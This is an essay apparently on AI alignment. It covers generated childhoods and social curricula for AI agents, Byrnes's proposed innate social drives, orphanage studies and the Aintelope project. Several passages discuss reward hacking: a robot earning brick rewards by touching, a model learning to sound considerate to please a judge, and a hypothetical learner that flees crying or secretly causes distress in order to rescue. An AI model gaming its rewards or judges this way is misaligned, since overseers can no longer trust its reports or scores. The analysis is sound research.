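Zhang and colleagues argue against formulas for novelty by citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An agent can score highly on such a formula by producing endless trivial variations. A language model's opinion of what is interesting is also a measure, so the law should apply to it too.

OMNI-EPIC relies on a model's judgment of what is interesting both to propose tasks and to filter them. Its main measure of progress also counts only tasks that a model judges interesting, so OMNI-EPIC unsurprisingly outperforms a version of itself without the judge. OMNI-EPIC also produced more varied tasks, which is more convincing evidence because variety was measured without using a model's judgment.

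The risk also depends on whether any part of the system is trained to win the judge's approval. OMNI-EPIC's task generator isn't, because its language models aren't updated during the run. A generator rewarded for each approval might learn to write exciting descriptions of familiar tasks. The robot does learn from generated rewards, and these can be easier to get than the designers intended. On the construction site, for example, it gets the reward for picking up a brick as soon as it touches one. The separate test of success reduces this problem, but in a study with 50 people, that test agreed with human judgement only 72.7% of the time.

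Training on conversations is more vulnerable to flaws in the judge, because the model learns directly from the judge's scores and could learn to sound considerate without being so. Using several judges and having people check a sample would help. So would giving the other characters something real to lose, because a partner who needs the bucket and doesn't get it is worse off however politely the model refuses.

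### Relationships on paper

A scenario can state that two characters have been friends for years and that one of them broke a promise last week. But the agents playing them never spent those years together, and neither lost anything when the promise was broken. They have only the description, which the learner may treat as another instruction.

Delays in social understanding among deaf children of hearing parents suggest that talk about other people's minds matters to children's development. Stories like ExploreToM's might give an agent some of the talk those children missed. Starting from an invented past can also save training time, as it did for the Overcooked agents that became better partners after practising from unfamiliar starting situations. A learner could begin on the day after a broken promise without first playing many friendly games.

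The agents have to produce what happens after that. In OpenSocialJax, for example, Claude's agents stopped trusting their teammates through experience, without a prompt telling them to. A generator could write the first morning in the playground and then leave the same agents together, with memories and with buckets they need. If the learner breaks a promise in the third game, the playmate can refuse to lend it anything in the fourth.

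## How much would a generated childhood shape an agent with built-in social drives?

Suppose the learner breaks a promise and its playmate stops lending it her bucket. A learner that cares only about sandcastles loses just the use of the bucket, while one that also minds upsetting her, or minds what she thinks of it, suffers a second loss. That second loss depends on the learner's own reward function, so a generator can't create it just by writing better playmates.

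Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed giving brain-like AI innate social drives. He says that suitable social drives and suitable life experience together should produce an AI with prosocial goals. A generated childhood could supply the experience but not the drives. In his January 2026 revision of the proposal, Byrnes is much surer that the AI needs the drives than he is about what its experience should be like.

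In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes focuses on sympathy, which makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that she is suffering, and approval, which makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of you. He worries that sympathy alone could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, since that would make them feel good. The desire for approval works against this because in people it grows into pride in being honest and respecting what others want. Nobody yet knows how to write the code for these drives, and Byrnes expects that copying the human versions directly could go wrong in many ways.

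### Why a good upbringing isn't enough

Byrnes argues against the common suggestion to skip built-in social drives and raise an AI in a loving family. He says people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that it often ends with someone badly injured.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, calls the underlying mistake the "detached lever fallacy". The name comes from a science fiction story in which an alien ship can pass through asteroids, and a captain pries off one of its levers and takes it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Kind parents are like the lever, and whatever evolution built into the child is like the machinery.

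An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it also has to sense the cold and respond to it. An observer who sees the fur grow when the cold arrives may overlook this machinery and attribute the fur entirely to the cold. Similarly, children who grow up hearing a jumble of simplified languages end up speaking one with a full grammar, so they must be adding something that wasn't in what they heard. Yudkowsky concludes that programming an AI to be kind whatever happens would be easier than programming it to become kind if its parents are.

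He was thinking of responses that programmers would have to write. Language models have since picked up many human responses from text. But *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* argues that this won't help with brain-like AI, because language models get most of their abilities by imitating people, while a brain-like AI would learn from reward. Byrnes's example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice.

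Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy doesn't need its own drive. In his view, it arises naturally when an agent learns to predict its own rewards, without having evolved for its social benefits. An agent that has learned to expect pain when it falls might also expect pain when someone else falls. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes objects that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. When a playmate falls, the learner's own knee doesn't hurt, so it should soon learn that the playmate's falls don't matter to it.

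Upbringing can still produce some social behaviour without social drives. When researchers raised artificial agents together, with curiosity as their only reward, the agents learned to imprint on one another, as ducklings do on their mother. But an agent can follow its companions without caring whether they are hurt. In the prisoner's dilemmas Rosseau and colleagues studied, agents helped their relatives because their reward function included part of their relatives' rewards.

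Jilk and colleagues avoided the detached lever fallacy in 2017 by proposing to install human-like social drives first and then raise the AI among people. They thought the drives might also be essential for developing its intelligence. Byrnes thinks this upbringing would probably work but doubts that it is necessary or practical. One of the co-authors has since lost confidence in the approach, both because the drives are so hard to reverse-engineer and because people behave well partly due to the society around them, where an AI's position would be very different.

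### Would the effects of childhood last?

The effects of a generated childhood might fade, even in an agent with the right drives. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning throughout its life, as people do. Parents can often shape how a child behaves at home, but once the child has lived for years in a distant city, other habits may suit them better. He suggests, as a starting point, that designers should mostly forget about the childhood environment, because in the long run the agent will settle into whatever behavior suits its drives and the real world.

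For example, an agent might learn to share because its playmates refuse to play with it when it doesn't. If it later works among people who never retaliate, it will stop sharing unless its drives make sharing worthwhile.

Byrnes gives several reasons why this is too simple. People who grow up in very different cultures have different ideas about what makes a good life, and they don't live long enough for those differences to disappear. An AI might do something irreversible soon after its childhood, before the real world had corrected it. It could also make its childhood desires permanent by rewriting its own code. And its childhood might be so unlike any human one that we can learn little about the effects from human experience.

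Designers could also partly control how long the effects of childhood last. Young geese learn what to follow during a few hours soon after hatching, and then keep following it, even if it is a boot. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) calls this a critical period, because its effects are permanent. A sensitive period, such as the one in which babies become attached to a caregiver, leaves some room for later change. Programmers could build a critical period into an agent by letting it learn what counts as kindness during childhood and then freezing the part of the agent that learned this.

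Byrnes sees a dilemma in whether the agent should keep updating its sense of what is good. If it does, it may eventually meet situations where the feedback no longer matches what its designers meant. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until the old lessons no longer mean what they did. He leans towards continued updating, as in people, which would give childhood less influence.

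### What early deprivation did to children

Studies of Romanian orphanages offer a partial test of these ideas. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001, and *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* describes it as the first randomised controlled trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. The researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to assign half the children to foster families they had trained and half to the usual care. They compared both groups with 72 children who had always lived with their families.

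*Foster Care Leads to Sustained Cognitive Gains following Severe Early Deprivation* (Humphreys, King and colleagues, 2022) reports results at age 18, 16 years after the children were randomly assigned to foster care or the usual care. Those assigned to foster care had an average IQ 9 points higher than the others. Because the assignment was random, this is strong evidence that foster care caused the difference.

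Besides IQ, the trial measured callous and unemotional traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review, reports mixed results at age 12. The two groups' overall scores on a questionnaire for parents did not differ significantly, but children assigned to the usual care were 7.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off for a high level of these traits. The effect was stronger in boys, and for them it seemed to depend on whether a caregiver had responded to their distress at 42 months. The caregiver's warmth did not explain it. This hints that the important factor is a partner who reacts to what the child does, as in the still-face studies, although the trial did not randomize caregivers' responsiveness.

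The trial can't show what early childhood does by itself, because the foster children's better care continued for years. The researchers also let children in the other group leave the institutions, and many eventually did, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* notes that by about age 12, the children had spent from 4% to 100% of their lives in an institution.

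The English and Romanian Adoptees Study separates early experience from later experience better. It followed children who moved from Romanian institutions to fairly well-off British homes after Romania's government fell in 1989. Almost no children had left the institutions before then, so the healthiest had not already found homes. Children who had spent more than six months in the institutions often had lasting problems, including symptoms resembling autism and being too familiar with strangers, according to *Do natural experiments have an important future*. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that those who had spent less than six months there were largely unaffected.

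Later support may still have helped the worse-affected children. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that psychological therapy or special educational support in childhood was associated with improving symptoms, after accounting for how long the deprivation had lasted. The researchers did not assign this support at random, so other differences between the families could explain the result.

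These findings are a reason not to ignore childhood, since years in a good home did not always undo the effects of severe early neglect. But they compare severe neglect with ordinary care, so they can't show whether an excellent childhood produces kinder adults than an average one. For an agent, they support providing some responsive company more strongly than perfecting the curriculum.

Deprivation may also have damaged the children's ability to learn. The Bucharest researchers found that it disrupted associative learning, the ability to learn that one thing predicts another. Training without others wouldn't change an artificial agent's learning algorithm unless designers built it that way, so an agent might recover more easily than a child. But an agent trained only in mazes would be more isolated than even a neglected child in an institution, who still sees other people.

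Nelson and colleagues describe how monkeys raised with peers instead of mothers became anxious and impulsive adults. Yet spending time with younger monkeys seemed to reverse many of the effects of early separation. Self-play resembles being raised by peers, since every partner is as inexperienced as the learner. Experiments on monkeys are weak evidence about software, but designers could test whether adding older or younger partners makes a difference.

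### Watching or taking part?

Raising an AI among people would also be slow. Byrnes estimates that computer chips run about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if programmers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running computations in parallel, a brain-like AI could think a thousand times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in about a week. If the training also required 5,000 hours of live conversation, that would take 30 weeks, even running day and night. Companies that avoided this requirement would have a large advantage.

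Several copies of the agent could talk to different people at once and then combine what they learned. Byrnes thinks ten separate one-hour conversations might teach almost as much as ten hours in a row. That seems less likely for lessons about relationships, because a learner that breaks a promise has to wait to see how the same person treats it afterwards, and talking to nine other people won't shorten the wait. Generated partners avoid this problem because the simulation can run their following week as fast as the learner's.

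But the agent may not need many partners of any kind. Byrnes suspects that people learn more about social life by watching others than by interacting with them. He bases this partly on Lancy's evidence that deliberate teaching is rare in many societies. A child can choose whom to watch, guess what they will do next and practise it later. An AI could do the same with videos, which can run at high speed. Designers could label the people in the videos to show the AI whom to admire.

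If he is right, interactive curricula matter less than their designers hope. The delays among deaf children with hearing parents are consistent with his view, because they show that children need access to conversation but not that they have to take part in it. Those children could watch people all day but couldn't follow what people were saying, whereas an AI watching videos could.

Byrnes thinks videos could activate an agent's sympathy but not its desire for approval, because nobody in a video is thinking about the agent. He therefore wants it to talk to real people as well. This leaves interactive training with the narrower role of teaching an agent how its own behaviour affects what others think of it, such as whether they forgive it after it apologises.

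Generated partners might shape the agent's social drives badly if they have no feelings. The drives need some way of recognising people, and Byrnes suggests using cues such as faces and speech. If the agent grows up with playmates that have human faces and voices, then works out that they are only programs, it might learn to ignore those cues and later feel nothing for real people. Or it might go on caring about anything with a face, including teddy bears. Such a childhood could encourage either of these mistakes, both of which worry Byrnes.

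### A teacher that looks for suffering

If an agent has social drives, a teacher that chooses games by regret could treat the agent's selfishness as a mistake, as in the earlier example of the shared bucket. Another hypothetical example shows how this could help or go wrong.

The learner can earn 5 points by picking apples. In some games, its playmate is locked in a shed, and the learner loses 10 points if it hears her cry throughout the game. Letting her out stops the loss. If there is a key under a flowerpot, the learner does best to fetch it at once. It then misses 1 point's worth of apples and loses 1 point from the crying before the door opens. At first, the learner doesn't know how to help and just picks apples.

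| Game | Best possible return | Learner's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playmate is happy | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Playmate is locked in, no key | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Playmate is locked in, key under flowerpot | 3 | −5 | 8 |

The teacher picks the third game. It chooses games in which a playmate suffers and the learner could have helped, and it avoids games in which no help is possible for the same reason that it avoids unsolvable mazes. Once the learner has found the key, the teacher needs a harder problem. The next playmate might look cheerful while feeling sad, or might not know that help is available. The learner would then have to work out what she feels and believes, so the curriculum could lead from simple rescues to social understanding.

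The table assumes that the learner can hear the crying everywhere. If it could move out of earshot and still pick all the apples, the best possible return would be 5 in every game. A learner that fetched the key would still earn only 3, so the teacher would count the rescue as a mistake with a regret of 2. The game without a key would have a regret of 10, so the teacher would keep choosing it, and the learner would learn to walk away from crying.

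People face the same temptation. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that sympathy motivates people to relieve suffering but also to avoid noticing it. They may look away, decide that the sufferer is an enemy or convince themselves that she is fine. He thinks people resist the temptation partly because they like to imagine others admiring their compassion.

In a simulation, designers could base the penalty on whether the playmate is suffering, regardless of what the learner hears. But an agent in the real world can respond only to what it perceives or believes, so the temptation to leave her would return. A desire for approval might help if the playmate could find out that the learner had left and would remember it.

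Rewarding relief directly would also give the learner a reason to cause distress. If it got 4 points each time the crying stopped and lost none when the crying started, it could earn 20 points by locking her in and letting her out five times. Taking away 4 points whenever the crying started would cancel this gain. An agent that also wanted gratitude might still cause trouble secretly and then come to the rescue.

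Even with better scoring, the teacher would have little reason to choose a happy playmate. A learner raised this way might assume that anyone who is struggling needs rescuing, and take over a jigsaw puzzle from a child who was enjoying it. Designers could include games in which the learner annoys the playmate and loses her approval by interfering.

The playmates may also learn to exploit the learner. A playmate that earns reward from apples could discover that crying makes the learner hand them over. The learner would then have to tell real distress from fake, while the playmate got better at faking it. This would be a kind of social autocurriculum, but the learner might instead stop responding to crying. There is also an ethical problem. If Byrnes is right to expect brain-like AI to be conscious, and the playmates are brain-like too, a teacher that looks for suffering would create real suffering.

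### Aintelope's first steps

Aintelope, a small volunteer project that began in Hamburg in 2022, set out to test some of Byrnes's ideas in simulation. Its members quickly built a toy world with a simple learning agent and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources. They planned to show first that a few instincts could produce complex behaviour and speed up learning in a single agent. They would then test whether a few instincts could make agents in groups behave as if they valued altruism or honesty.

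*aintelope project update*, a status report from early 2024, describes work on a simulated savanna and on agents with several instincts at once. It gives no results on altruism or honesty. Much of the reported progress is in software and organisation, which is unsurprising because the team had relied on volunteers with full-time jobs. The project had registered as a non-profit company and obtained funding for two members from September 2023 to February 2024.

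Testing Byrnes's sum would require varying childhood as well as instincts. Researchers could raise agents with and without social drives, some of each kind among responsive partners and others alone, then move them all to the same unfamiliar group and let them keep learning. If the agents with drives soon behaved alike regardless of upbringing, designers could worry less about childhood. The researchers would also need to record how each agent behaved in its first few days there, because Byrnes worries that a powerful AI could do permanent harm before it had time to adjust.
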